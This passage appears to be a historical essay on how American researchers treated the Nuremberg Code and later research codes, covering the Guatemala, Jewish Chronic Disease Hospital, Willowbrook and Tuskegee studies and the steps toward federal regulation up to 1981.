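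The staff had several explanations for why researchers treated patients differently. Patients were already in the hospital and were less able to tell research from treatment. The researcher was usually also their doctor, and some researchers cited the benefit of the treatment to justify an experiment they had not mentioned. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist and law professor on the committee, had read nine of the interviews and was struck by one senior investigator who resented the inquiry. The investigator said that doctors in ordinary practice did far more dangerous things to patients, with fewer safeguards, and did not talk to them much either. The investigator had a point about ordinary practice, but patients accept the risk of treatment for their own sake, while an experiment may put them at risk for the sake of others. Katz thought that researchers who merged treatment and research were overlooking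 the possibility that research needed its own rules.

Money may have made the problem worse. Government funding for medical research grew quickly after the war and created a new career, that of the physician who was also a full-time investigator and needed publications to succeed. Many of the interviewed doctors brought up this change themselves, and some had found that the demands of research conflicted with those of patient care. Lederer would not say that the money had made researchers less sensitive to their subjects. The interviews can't settle that, because nobody had recorded comparable interviews with the smaller number of researchers working before the war.

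### An older custom

The Code probably did not cause the better treatment of healthy volunteers, because the practice of seeking their consent predated it. ACHRE's *Introduction* to its chapter on the period notes that researchers who worked with healthy subjects could cite a tradition of consent going back at least to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments at the start of the century. Infectious disease researchers had long obtained written consent from people they planned to infect or vaccinate.

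Written agreements are older still, although they did not always do much to protect the subject's rights. *Research, Human*, an encyclopedia article, describes a nineteenth-century contract between the American physician William Beaumont and Alexis St. Martin, whose stomach wound had healed with an opening through which Beaumont could study digestion. St. Martin signed on as Beaumont's "covenant servant" and agreed to assist with whatever experiments Beaumont chose to make on his stomach, in return for board, lodging and $150 a year. The contract bound him to continue with experiments that the Nuremberg Code would have let him leave.

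The interviews also suggest that some doctors asked for consent out of an older custom. Those who said they had asked for it credited personal conviction, their families or the physicians who trained them. One, who had worked with healthy subjects, told ACHRE that he had not needed the Nuremberg Code because its principles only summed up what researchers were already doing. The Nuremberg judges' claim that researchers already followed such rules fairly described work like his, but it was wrong about research on hospital wards.

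If the Code had led researchers to ask healthy subjects for consent, it should have led them to ask patients too, because its first point makes no exception for patients. That the custom did not extend to patients suggests that researchers were following something else. The difference also has a practical explanation, which is that researchers have to recruit healthy people, who will want to know what is going to happen and why they should agree to it, while patients are already in the hospital and expect doctors to do things to them. Jon Harkness, a historian on the ACHRE staff, asked whether the good record of infectious disease research reflected the ethics of that field at all, or only the fact that it happened to use healthy people.

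Andrew Ivy, who had supplied much of the Code's text, apparently did not share the general view. Herman Wigodsky, who had worked under him, told ACHRE that Ivy did not distinguish between the sick and the healthy: "Research was research." ACHRE nevertheless thought the AMA's House of Delegates would probably have hesitated to endorse Ivy's rules if they had explicitly covered every kind of clinical research. If so, the AMA was able to adopt the voluntary consent requirement in 1946 partly because few delegates thought it applied to their own patients.

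### "A good code for barbarians"

Katz, whom Moreno quotes, said that most researchers thought Nuremberg had produced "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". In *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991), the historian David Rothman found that American doctors saw the defendants simply as Nazis, and thought a code written in response to them was irrelevant to the United States. One doctor told ACHRE that he and his colleagues had no reason to think the Code concerned them because, unlike the defendants, they were not murderers.

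Moreno gives four reasons for this attitude. Researchers thought the Nazi experiments were too extreme to be relevant to civilized scientists who followed their consciences. They considered a concentration camp far crueller than any normal research setting, even a prison. They believed that the Hippocratic tradition, which tells doctors to benefit the sick and avoid harming them, was enough for the profession to police itself. And they saw that requiring every subject's own consent did not fit some of the people important research depended on, including children.

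The first two reasons explain why doctors felt no kinship with the defendants, but they are weak arguments against a code whose wording covers all research on people. Katz was more generous at the January 1995 meeting, where he said researchers were right, up to a point, that some aspects of the camp experiments had nothing to teach them, because no one had ever experimented on people so atrociously. But he said they were wrong to ignore everything else the trial could have taught them. He added that many who disparaged the Code had not read it carefully.

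The appeal to Hippocrates fails for a different reason. Ruth Macklin, a philosopher on the committee, pointed out that the Hippocratic tradition did not include consent and advised doctors to keep things from patients. One of the interviewed physicians said that the oath had not been written for physician-investigators, whom he considered new in medical history in 1945 and 1946. A doctor could therefore follow the oath and still use a patient in a harmless experiment without telling him.

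The profession also did little policing. ACHRE notes that AMA membership came automatically with membership in county and state medical societies, which doctors often needed to work at local hospitals. The societies therefore had leverage over doctors. But when the AMA adopted its three requirements for experiments on people, it condemned experiments that did not meet them without attaching a penalty. The courts were no threat either. No American court cited the Nuremberg Code until 1973, according to research by the lawyer George Annas that Moreno reports.

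Ignorance does not fully explain the researchers' conduct. American newspapers did not follow the trial closely, but the verdicts were on the front page of *The New York Times*, and the staff found that the interviewed doctors had known about both the trial and the atrocities. Popular magazines also ran occasional articles about "human guinea pigs". Some later defenders of the period argue that human research was so new that its ethics had not had time to develop. In *Strangers at the Bedside*, Rothman rejects this argument because neither human experimentation nor its ethics was a recent invention. He also asks why outsiders shuddered when they read about the experiments if standards were really so crude. He does accept that postwar laboratories and investigators differed substantially from earlier ones.

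The last reason, about children, was a serious objection, and it became more important when doctors began to write codes of their own.

### Wards where patients knew

Some hospital doctors did take principles like the Code's seriously with patients. *Experiment Perilous* (1959), by the sociologist Renée Fox, describes a small research ward for men with metabolic diseases at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston, which she observed in the early 1950s. The physicians there both treated the men and experimented on them. According to Moreno, Fox found the physicians highly sensitive to the ethical dilemmas of doing both, and she paraphrased the Nuremberg Code to state the principle behind their use of human subjects.

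The paraphrase was Fox's, so it does not prove that the doctors had the text in mind. They might have reached similar principles by getting to know very ill patients over weeks of care. A sociologist's presence may also have made them more careful. Even so, the ward shows that doctors could do research on seriously ill people while following something like the Code. It also shows that a group of doctors can keep to demanding principles without outside enforcement if they already believe in those principles and work closely enough to notice one another's behaviour. But these doctors had no authority over other wards, so a patient's protection depended on which doctors admitted him.

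A second example, from Stanford, had a stronger mechanism for ensuring consent, but it dates from the late 1960s, after the period this section covers. Eli Glatstein, a cancer specialist on ACHRE, told the committee that when he trained in radiation therapy there, the doctors checked each patient's chart together every week for a pathology report confirming the cancer and a signed consent. Once or twice a year they found the consent missing and stopped treatment until the patient had given it. Private patients and charity patients got the same explanation.

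This was a real check, because colleagues saw the chart and could halt the work. Glatstein believed the practice was long established, but he saw it only in the late 1960s, after the government had begun to require review of the research it funded. He supposed that his department head had brought it from NIH. This is doubtful, at least for the review rule of NIH's own research hospital, because the hospital adopted that rule in 1953 and Glatstein recalled that his department head reached Stanford around 1949.

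Unlike most of the other doctors in the oral history project, a Stanford radiologist said that the Nuremberg principles were "surely familiar to everyone that I came across". Glatstein pointed out that many of the department's doctors were Jewish, as was the radiologist. Ruth Faden, who chaired ACHRE, thought it made sense that doctors who identified with the victims of the Holocaust would be more sensitive to the Code. This is no more than a promising lead, because the evidence is one interview and one committee member's memories. If it is correct, the Code influenced some hospital doctors as intended, through people who had a personal reason to read it as a warning to themselves.

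### Presumed consent

By the end of the 1950s, leading American researchers knew the Code well enough to object to particular words in it. In 1959 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, reprinted all ten points in the AMA's journal with his criticisms. He thought strictly requiring the legal capacity to consent would cripple research on mental illness, and that subjects often could not understand an experiment as fully as the Code called for.

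The same year, a conference of the National Society for Medical Research proposed changing the consent rule to accept consent that was either explicit or reasonably presumed. Scientists had founded the society in 1946 to defend research against opponents of animal experiments, and Ivy was its secretary-treasurer for its first eight years, according to ACHRE.

Those last words would have removed most of the rule's force in hospitals. A researcher who presumes consent decides that the patient would agree if asked, and he makes that judgment while wanting to go ahead. The patient learns nothing about the experiment and gets no chance to refuse. The proposal was not confined to cases where presumption can reasonably be defended, such as when the only research procedure is an extra test on blood that a nurse has already drawn. It would have made the written standard match what many doctors were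 already doing to patients.

### Harvard and the Army

In 1961 the Army began to put its principles for research on volunteers into its contracts with universities. These principles derived from the Wilson memorandum of 1953 and repeated much of the Nuremberg Code. Before 1961, a Harvard researcher could ignore the Code without penalty. The contract clause was a grant condition, a rule that a researcher must accept to receive funding, and breaking it could put the money at risk.

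Harvard Medical School objected. In an official document, Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, repeated the old argument that the Code was a response to Nazi atrocities and was not necessarily relevant to American medical research or adequate for it. The school also doubted that researchers could tell subjects everything about an experiment whose outcome nobody knew, or that many subjects would understand a full explanation. Beecher drafted an alternative statement for the school that accepted consent as an aim but placed more weight on the relationship of trust between investigator and subject.

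Beecher had been thinking about these questions for at least a decade. He had done research on LSD, and the chief US Army surgeon in Europe had warned him that research for mind control violated the Nuremberg Code, according to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist*. In 1952 he wrote to a Navy colleague that he was "much concerned about some moral problems growing out of human experimentation", and he discussed them with the dean of Harvard Divinity School. In 1966 he would publish a famous exposé of unethical research. He understood and cared about the ethical problems, but he opposed the Army's clause because he believed that a conscientious investigator protected subjects better than a rule could.

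In 1962 the Army's surgeon general, Leonard Heaton, agreed that the principles were guidelines rather than rigid rules, and the Army accepted Harvard's substitute.

The Army could have enforced its clause by refusing to pay, whereas the Nuremberg judges had given no one the power to enforce the Code. But the Army wanted the research, and Harvard's researchers had other sources of money. Fox had watched doctors follow principles close to the Code at the Brigham, one of Harvard's teaching hospitals. Some Harvard doctors evidently accepted such principles in practice, but the school would not accept them as conditions that a sponsor could enforce. Its resistance is some of the best evidence that researchers expected an enforceable code to affect them in ways the unenforced Code had not. There is no sign that the clause changed any study at Harvard before the Army withdrew it.

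### The Declaration of Helsinki

Meanwhile, doctors outside the United States were writing a code for the whole profession. In 1954 the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a short set of principles on human experimentation, which dealt separately with healthy and sick subjects. The principles required researchers to explain to every subject the nature of the experiment, the reason for it and its risk. They also required written consent, either from the subject or from a legally responsible person if the subject could not consent.

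The association's ethics committee then worked on a fuller code. A draft published in 1962 would have barred experiments on prisoners and on children in institutions. The final version, which the association adopted at Helsinki in June 1964, contained neither ban. American researchers had much to lose from the bans, because they tested many new drugs on prisoners and many vaccines on children in institutions.

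ACHRE describes the Declaration of Helsinki as the international medical profession's attempt to write a code that fit the realities of medical research. The most important of these was that doctors often experimented on patients while treating them, so the Declaration set separate rules for research combined with medical care and for research that could not benefit the subject.

For nontherapeutic research, the 1964 text was close to the Nuremberg Code. The doctor had to explain the nature, purpose and risk of the work, and could not begin without the subject's free and informed consent. Consent was normally to be in writing, which the Code had not required. The subject could withdraw at any time, whereas the Code had allowed withdrawal only when continuing seemed impossible to the subject. A legal guardian could consent for someone who was legally incompetent.

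Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a doctor whose research was part of treatment was to obtain consent after a full explanation "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". The Nuremberg Code required a doctor who wanted to try an experimental drug on a competent adult with cancer to tell him so and get his agreement, but the Declaration let the doctor say nothing if he judged that the news would distress the patient too much. The US drug law of 1962 contained a similar exception. The Declaration gave an explicit right to withdraw only to subjects of nontherapeutic research.

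Critics say the Declaration diluted the Nuremberg Code. Judges wrote the Code after hearing from people who had survived experiments, while the Declaration came from the profession that carried out medical research. The Code put consent first and called it "absolutely essential". Under the Declaration, doctors should seek consent from many patients only when they thought it wise. The doctor also decided whether a study counted as treatment, so an investigator who described his work as therapy could put his patients under the weaker rule. Researchers at NIH's hospital could similarly avoid committee review by deciding that a procedure was not unusual.

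Defenders of the Declaration reply that nobody could have applied the Nuremberg Code as written, since its requirement of legal capacity ruled out consent by a parent or guardian. In 1954 more than a million American schoolchildren took part, with their parents' permission, in the field trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Read literally, the Code forbade that trial, as well as research on emergency treatment for unconscious patients and most research on severe dementia. Katz, who generally defended the Code, conceded to ACHRE that applying it strictly would probably have made much clinical research impossible, but said that researchers could at least have proposed changes or interpreted its provisions.

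The defenders are right about children and the very ill, and the Declaration improved on the Nuremberg Code by letting guardians consent for them. If a code forbids a trial that almost everyone considers right, doctors are more likely to ignore the rest of it. But this argument does not justify the same section's exception for patient psychology, which applied to competent adults who could have understood an explanation and refused. The German guidelines of 1931 had covered patients, and allowed a legal representative to consent for them, without any such exception.

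The two codes hardly differed on enforcement. The World Medical Association had no power over individual doctors, and the 1964 Declaration did not require a committee or anyone else to approve a study. The Declaration's clearest advantage over the Nuremberg Code was that it explicitly covered patients, so hospital researchers could no longer say that the code did not apply to them. It gave patients an explicit right, at least on paper, to have any experiment that could not help them explained and to refuse to take part.

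### What medical departments had in writing

A hospital could have turned either code into its own procedure without an outside enforcer. The research hospital at NIH did so in 1953, and researchers elsewhere regarded it as a leader. But Harkness told ACHRE that people outside NIH saw little connection between its system and their own work. NIH was paying for a growing share of that work but did not ask the universities to copy its rules.

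In the early 1960s the Law-Medicine Research Institute at Boston University, with NIH funding, tried to find out what universities had done on their own. Irving Ladimer, one of the two former NIH administrators in ACHRE's oral history project, helped lead its work on clinical research. The institute sent a questionnaire to university departments of medicine. Of the 52 that replied, nine had a written procedure for research on people.

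That is about one in six, and the true share was probably lower, since departments with a procedure to describe had more reason to answer. The figure doesn't show how researchers behaved. Fox's ward had managed without a formal code of its own, as far as her account shows, and a department with a written procedure might have ignored it. But in the other 43 departments, a new researcher had no local written guidance on when to ask a patient for consent, and a colleague who thought a study was wrong had no written departmental rule to cite against it.

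## Studies that went on under the codes, 1946 to 1972

Government officials approved some of the best-known abusive studies of this period, public agencies paid for others, and medical journals printed the results of most of them. Any of the people involved could have read the Nuremberg Code or the AMA's three requirements. These studies became famous because they were shocking, so they are poor evidence of how common abuse was, but better evidence of what people in authority did when a study broke their own profession's declared principles.

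### Infections in Guatemala

In 1946 the US Public Health Service began experiments in Guatemala on preventing the sexually transmitted infections syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid. John Cutler, one of its doctors, ran them. By 1948 his team had deliberately exposed about 1,300 soldiers, prisoners, psychiatric patients and sex workers to these infections without their informed consent, and had recorded treating only about half of them. Investigators later found evidence of 83 deaths but could not tell how many the experiments had caused, according to Yee's *Bioethics commission rules Guatemalan STD research unethical*.

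The AMA's requirements and the Nuremberg Code both appeared while the project was under way, but Cutler already knew the rule. In 1943 and 1944 he and some of the same colleagues had explained the risks to prisoners at Terre Haute, Indiana, and obtained their written consent before infecting them with gonorrhoea. The project therefore can't be defended, as old research usually is, by saying that later generations are judging it by new standards. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, in *Ethically Impossible* (2011), found gross violations even by the researchers' own understanding of the practices of their time.

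Their superiors knew as well. Ross (2011), in *US Doctors Infected Hundreds of Guatemalans with Syphilis*, reports that the surgeon general and a long list of government, military and academic experts approved the studies. In 1948 Richard Arnold, who supervised Cutler's work from the United States, wrote to Cutler that he was uneasy about using psychiatric patients, who could not consent. He also warned that if an outside organization heard of it, it would "raise a lot of smoke". Arnold suggested leaving the location and the type of subject out of the report, but he did not tell Cutler to stop.

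The experiments ended that year, after the surgeon general who had backed them left office. Nobody appears to have stopped them on ethical grounds. The public learned of them only in 2010, after the historian Susan Reverby found Cutler's papers in a university archive.

### The cancer-cell injections

In July 1963 Chester Southam, a researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, had live cancer cells injected under the skin of 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. He knew that healthy people rejected such cells quickly and that cancer patients took longer. He wanted to find out whether the delay came from cancer or just from being ill, so he needed very sick people who did not have cancer. The doctors told the patients that the injection was a test of their resistance to disease, but did not tell them that the cells were cancerous. Southam was confident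 that the patients would reject the cells, and thought the word "cancer" would frighten them needlessly.

He seems to have been right about the risk, since the injections apparently caused no lasting harm. But under both the Nuremberg Code and the AMA's requirements, the patients had the right to decide whether to accept that risk. Emmanuel Mandel, the hospital's medical director, had agreed to the study. The Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society funded it, according to ACHRE.

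Three young doctors at the hospital refused to give the injections, but the study went ahead, and they later resigned. William Hyman, a member of the hospital's board, went to court to see the patients' records. Newspapers reported the story in early 1964, long after the injections had ended.

New York's Board of Regents, which controlled medical licences in the state, held a disciplinary hearing and found Southam and Mandel guilty of unprofessional conduct and of fraud or deceit in the practice of medicine. It suspended their licences for a year, then stayed the suspension and put them on probation, so both could continue to practise. This was still enforcement, because a body outside the hospital examined a study and penalized the doctors for keeping patients ignorant, even though nobody could show an injury. The Board acted only because people inside the hospital had spoken out.

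Southam's colleagues took a milder view. The American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice-president in 1967, and he became its president the next year. A finding of fraud had not cost him his standing among other cancer researchers. The election doesn't prove that they approved of deceiving patients. They may have thought that New York had singled him out for something many of them did, or they may simply have admired his science. But a younger researcher following the case could reasonably have concluded that the state might embarrass him and that his profession would not hold it against him.

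### Willowbrook and its defenders

Saul Krugman, a paediatrician at New York University, began his hepatitis studies in 1956 at the Willowbrook State School, a badly overcrowded institution for intellectually disabled children on Staten Island. His team deliberately infected newly admitted children with the virus to follow the disease from the start and test ways of preventing it. His hepatitis unit admitted more than 700 children over about fifteen years.

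Krugman worked openly. He published in leading journals, had military funding, and was still defending the work in a lecture to medical students in 1974. He argued that hepatitis was so common at Willowbrook that most new children would catch it within months whatever he did. In his unit they caught it under close medical care, in clean quarters away from the measles, dysentery and respiratory infections that spread through the rest of the school. The disease was usually mild in young children and left them immune to that strain. Their parents had consented. The research was also valuable, because it showed that there were two distinct kinds of hepatitis and contributed to a vaccine.

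In 1971 Stephen Goldby, a British doctor, wrote to *The Lancet* that Krugman's work was "unjustifiable". He asked whether it could be right to experiment on a child, disabled or not, who could get no benefit from it. The journal's editors agreed. According to ACHRE, the editors of *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* were among those who defended Krugman.

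Krugman's defence has some merit. Unlike the patients in Brooklyn, the children had someone who was told about the infection and could refuse. Many of them were also plausibly safer in his unit than on the ordinary wards. But the State of New York, which ran Willowbrook, could have made those wards safer by reducing the crowding and filth that spread the disease. The consent was also weaker than it sounds, because parents who could not cope at home could get their child in by agreeing to the research. For a time from late 1964, the school was too full for ordinary admissions, while the hepatitis unit still had places.

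The codes did not settle the dispute because they contradicted one another. The Nuremberg Code, read literally, forbade the studies, while the Declaration of Helsinki allowed them with a guardian's consent. New AMA guidelines in 1966 allowed research on children only if competent adults would not be suitable subjects, a hard test to meet for a disease that adults also catch. Katz and colleagues point out that nobody explained such discrepancies or told researchers which document to follow. They call such codes "unelaborated tablets of exhortation". Krugman and his critics could each fairly cite a respectable code in support of their position.

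*The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the controversy on 24 March 1971, and the deliberate infections ended in the early 1970s. It is hard to say how much the publicity contributed, because Krugman already had most of his results. No licensing board acted against him, and in 1983 he received a Lasker Award, one of the highest honours in American medicine.

### Beecher's list

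Researchers who opposed stricter rules often said that abuse was rare. When the US Senate debated new drug legislation in 1962, they complained that mandatory consent would hold back new drugs to protect the public from a few criminals, according to the American College of Surgeons (2022). Henry Beecher, the Harvard anaesthetist who had opposed the Army's contract clause, used his colleagues' publications to test whether abuse was rare.

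In March 1965 Henry Beecher told a group of journalists at a conference in Michigan that breaches of ethics in experiments were "almost, one fears, universal". He described eighteen examples from the country's leading institutions. Some colleagues were furious that he had gone to the press, and said he had made exceptions look like the rule. He added 32 examples and submitted the paper to the AMA's journal, which rejected it. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published it in June 1966, after several revisions, with 22 examples. *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, by Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, recounts these events and says Beecher's paper prompted a reconsideration of research practice.

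The 22 examples included Willowbrook and the Brooklyn cancer-cell injections. In others, researchers withheld a treatment that doctors knew to be effective. In one study of typhoid fever, researchers gave the antibiotic chloramphenicol to 251 charity patients and withheld it from 157. About 8 percent of the treated patients died, compared with 23 percent of the others. Beecher calculated that 23 of those who died would have been expected to live if they had received the drug.

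Only two of the original 50 papers mentioned consent. Beecher did not make much of this, since a statement of consent is meaningless unless the reader knows what the patients had been told. He also thought patients would agree "on the basis of trust" to almost anything their doctor asked (quoted in History of Vaccines, *Vaccine Testing and Vulnerable Human Subjects*).

Beecher picked his 50 examples because they were bad, so they can't show how common such studies were. He had better evidence from 100 consecutive studies of people published in 1964 in a journal he considered excellent. He judged that 12 of them seemed unethical, and added that the problem would still be serious if only a quarter of those were. That gives a range of roughly 3 to 12 percent, based on one reader's judgement of one journal. The true figure could be higher if researchers didn't publish studies they knew were shameful,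 or lower if some explained everything to their patients but didn't write that down.

A later study by the sociologist Bernard Barber, based on interviews with researchers instead of their papers, had similar findings. According to Katz and colleagues, Barber concluded that most of the researchers seemed to live up to high ethical standards but that "a significant minority may not". The two studies make it hard to believe that only a few criminals committed breaches, though neither supports Beecher's remark that breaches were almost universal.

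### Conscience or rules

Beecher's article helped bring about federal rules on research, which was not the remedy he wanted. As in his dispute with the Army, he trusted a conscientious investigator more than formal consent, and he was not enthusiastic about review committees either.

Beecher had a point about consent, since a frightened patient can sign a form without understanding it. But his own list is the best argument against relying on the investigator. The researchers on it worked at respected institutions, and probably few of them considered themselves careless or cruel. Beecher admitted in his 1965 talk that work in his own laboratory had been open to criticism in earlier years. If someone who thought so hard about research ethics could miss problems in his own laboratory, others would too.

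One of his stronger proposals was that journals should refuse to publish improperly obtained data, however valuable it was. This would deny researchers something that every academic needed. Ingelfinger, in *The Unethical In Medical Ethics* (1975), wrote that *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which he edited, had tried to follow the suggestion, and that most editors of medical journals now seemed ready to do the same. Others preferred to publish sound results with a critical editorial. Either penalty came after the experiment, too late to protect the people in it.

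Maurice Pappworth, a London physician, raised the alarm in the British press in 1962, four years before Beecher's article. The next year he warned the profession that public outcry would eventually threaten all clinical research unless doctors themselves stopped the unethical minority. His book *Human Guinea Pigs* (1967) attacked some 200 projects in Britain and the United States and named the researchers and their institutions.

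Beecher had left out names and references. He told Pappworth he wanted to prevent criminal proceedings against the investigators. The omission protected investigators who may have deserved prosecution, and it kept patients from learning whether they had been in one of the studies. It may also have made the article easier for doctors to accept. Harkness and colleagues think Beecher's less aggressive approach had more immediate influence on research than Pappworth's, but they also note that the medical elite saw Beecher, unlike Pappworth, as one of its own.

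Pappworth named Ingelfinger, among others, for threading catheters into patients' liver veins without properly explaining why. Ingelfinger accepted that people no longer approved of this, and said that medicine needed its Pappworths. But he also found what looks like a serious error in Pappworth's book. It quoted an American scientist as saying that convicts were cheaper experimental material than chimpanzees, and cited a column in the *British Medical Journal*. Ingelfinger found nothing of the kind in that month's columns, and the columnist denied having written it.

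### Tuskegee

The Tuskegee syphilis study is the strongest counterexample to the idea that declared principles are enough to change conduct. The agency responsible for controlling syphilis ran the study for forty years.

The Public Health Service began the study in 1932 among poor Black men in Macon County, Alabama, to observe the course of untreated syphilis. The CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* reports 399 men with the disease and 201 without. The study was meant to last about six months, but in 1933 the doctors decided to follow the men until they died and then perform autopsies.

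The men did not know that they were in an experiment. In *Racism and Research*, Brandt (1978) used letters he found in the National Archives to show that the doctors recruited them by promising treatment for "bad blood", a local term that covered syphilis. The doctors gave the men ineffective medicines to keep them interested, and described a painful, purely diagnostic spinal tap as a "special free treatment". From 1935 the Milbank Memorial Fund, a private foundation, provided about $50 per man for burials, which helped persuade families to allow autopsies.

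The Public Health Service also worked to keep the men from getting treatment elsewhere. In 1934 it gave local doctors lists of the subjects and asked them not to treat the men. When the Army called up some of the men in the early 1940s and ordered them to start treatment, the Service gave the draft board a list of 256 men to exempt from treatment, and the board agreed. By 1952, when penicillin was becoming widely available, nearly 30 percent of the infected men had received some, but only 7.5 percent had received what doctors considered an adequate dose. Brandt estimates that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of advanced syphilis.

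Franz Ingelfinger called the study "dreadfully wrong" by the standards of 1975, but asked who could be sure that he would have protested in 1933, or even in 1953. That is a fair question to put to any individual critic, but it is a weaker argument about standards. Brandt shows that every major textbook recommended treating syphilis in its latent stage when the study began, and that in 1932 the Public Health Service itself published a paper saying so. Other defenders have argued that the old arsenic drugs were toxic and that penicillin would have come too late to help these men. A man might have refused treatment for those reasons, but nobody told the men that they had syphilis or what they could take for it.

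From 1946 on, the AMA's requirements, the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki all called for consent to research like the Tuskegee study. In February 1966 the surgeon general, who headed the Public Health Service, required institutions that received its grants to have committees review their research on people. Jay Katz, who sat on the panel that later investigated Tuskegee, complained in *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I* that nobody had reviewed the study under this policy, although the department running the study had issued it. The department had a narrow excuse, since the 1966 policy covered outside institutions, until it extended similar requirements to its own research in October 1967.

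### The review of 1969

On 6 February 1969 the agency's disease control centre in Atlanta, now the CDC, convened a committee to decide whether to continue the study. The committee was made up mostly of outside experts and could recommend ending the study, which was close to what reformers were asking for.

The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) lists who attended the meeting. The five committee members were two professors of medicine and public health, an eye specialist, Alabama's state health officer, and a staff member of the Milbank Memorial Fund, which had paid for the burials. Sidney Olansky, who had helped write one of the study's earlier reports, attended as an adviser. No lawyer attended, and nobody represented the men in the study. The meeting lasted three hours and ten minutes.

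The committee agreed that nobody would ever repeat such a study, but concluded that there was more to learn from this one and that the men should get treatment only if they had signs of active disease. The eye specialist, J. Lawton Smith, argued for continuing more bluntly: "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it." The committee's medical reason for withholding treatment was that penicillin can cause a violent and possibly fatal reaction in patients with late syphilis of the heart or nervous system. This danger called for care in treating each man, but it did not justify keeping all of them ignorant of the choice.

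One member repeatedly argued that the doctors had a moral obligation to treat the men. According to Katz, who had read a longer transcript, the others ignored him and reassured themselves that if they had good relations with the local medical society, "there would be no need to answer criticism". The CDC then sought and won the support of local doctors.

The following year two officials separately proposed an orderly end to the study. A third, James Lucas, recommended continuing it, although he wrote that nothing learned from it would prevent, find or cure a single case of infectious syphilis.

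In 1969 a committee reviewed the clearest violation in American medicine and approved it, although prior approval and committee review are supposed to make up for what a code lacks. The committee's members came from professions and institutions close to the study and treated the question as a scientific one. The agency that wanted the answer had chosen the members, set the agenda and supplied the advisers.

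### Peter Buxtun

Peter Buxtun, whose complaints led up to that meeting, had been hired by the Public Health Service in 1965 to trace people with venereal disease in San Francisco and persuade them to get tested. He was not a doctor. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* describes how he overheard a colleague talking about a man in Alabama whose doctor had got into trouble for giving him penicillin. Buxtun telephoned the centre in Atlanta, which posted him a set of reports on the study. He took them to the public library and compared them with the proceedings of the Nuremberg Doctors' Trial.

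Buxtun sent his superiors a letter in November 1966, asking whether anyone had told the men what the study was. William Brown, who ran the venereal disease branch, drafted a reply saying that the men were volunteers, "completely free to leave the study at any time", but apparently never sent it. In March 1967 officials summoned Buxtun to Atlanta. John Cutler, who had run the Guatemala experiments and was by then a senior figure in the Tuskegee study, angrily told him that the men were volunteers. Buxtun responded by reading aloud from one of the study's own reports, which stated that the men would not have cooperated without the burial money.

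Brown and Cutler offer one of the clearest examples in this history of a code adopted only on paper. They used the Nuremberg Code's language of volunteers and the freedom to withdraw to describe men who did not know they were in a study.

Buxtun wrote again in November 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, and warned that an all-Black study was "political dynamite". The 1969 committee met three months later. Buxtun had left the agency by then, but he kept telling people about the study, including a journalist who asked to be left alone. In 1972 he showed his documents to Edith Lederer, a reporter at the Associated Press, who passed them to her colleague Jean Heller.

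Heller's story appeared on 25 July 1972, and the government appointed an investigating panel on 28 August. On 16 November, Merlin Duval, the assistant secretary for health, ended the study on the panel's advice in a memorandum preserved by the National Archives. Seventy-four of the men with syphilis were still alive when the story broke. Their lawsuit led to a $10 million settlement (Stobbe, 2024, *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86*).

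### What exposure did

The newspaper story of July 1972 ended the study in less than four months, after Buxtun's internal complaints had failed for almost six years. The researchers had already published about a dozen articles on Tuskegee in the preceding twenty years, but few of the doctors who read them had objected. The physicians Count Gibson and Irwin Schatz were among those who did, and they had no more success than Buxtun. The newspaper story reached people outside medicine, who were more likely than the researchers' fellow doctors to imagine themselves or their relatives as the subjects. Some of these readers were senators with the power to hold hearings.

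The men in the study also learned from a reporter that they were in an experiment. For forty years they had thought they were receiving care, so they had been unable to refuse, complain, sue or use their right to leave.

Officials had always feared this kind of attention, but the fear did not improve their conduct. Arnold advised Cutler to leave the Guatemalan subjects out of his report. Brandt quotes the minutes of a 1965 meeting on Tuskegee, which record that the "racial issue" came up briefly and include a suggested answer in case anyone asked. The 1969 committee considered the local medical society. The Atomic Energy Commission had kept its plutonium reports secret. As long as officials believed they could control what the public learned, managing the information was the easiest response to the risk of scandal.

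The Nuremberg Code still played a part in how Tuskegee ended. Buxtun went to the library because he suspected that the study resembled the crimes of the Nazi doctors, and in the Code he found the exact rule his employer was breaking. His father was Jewish and his family had left Czechoslovakia because of the Nazis, so he, like the Stanford radiologists, read the Code as something that concerned people like him. It gave him grounds for his complaint and probably some of his persistence, but he could not use it to make anyone in Atlanta listen.

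Exposure also helps only the people whose case comes to light. It came more than sixty years too late for the Guatemalan subjects, and it came for the Tuskegee men only because one junior employee would not drop the matter and eventually met a reporter who would act on it. Beecher's 1966 article caused an uproar across American medicine, but Tuskegee was not among its 22 examples, and the study went on for another six years.

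## From grant condition to federal regulation, 1962 to 1981

While the Tuskegee study was still running, the US government slowly gained ways to stop research that broke rules on consent, mainly by setting conditions on federal funding and on permission to test new drugs. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) controlled both. It included the Public Health Service and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.

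| Step | What could be withheld | From whom | On whose finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Permission to ship an unapproved drug for testing; approval to sell it | The trial's sponsor, often a drug company or a doctor | The FDA |
| Public Health Service policy, February 1966 | A new, renewed or continued research grant | The university or hospital applying | The Public Health Service, relying on a committee at the institution |
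| HEW's guide for institutions, 1971 | Current HEW grants and eligibility for later ones | The institution and the researcher | The secretary of HEW |
| Regulations, 30 May 1974 | Permission to begin an HEW-funded study; the funding itself | The researcher; the institution | The institution's review board; HEW |
| National Research Act, 12 July 1974 | Research grants and contracts under the Public Health Service Act | Any institution without a satisfactory review board | The secretary of HEW |
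| Revised regulations, January 1981 | Continued approval of a study already under way | The researcher | The review board |

### Consent in drug law

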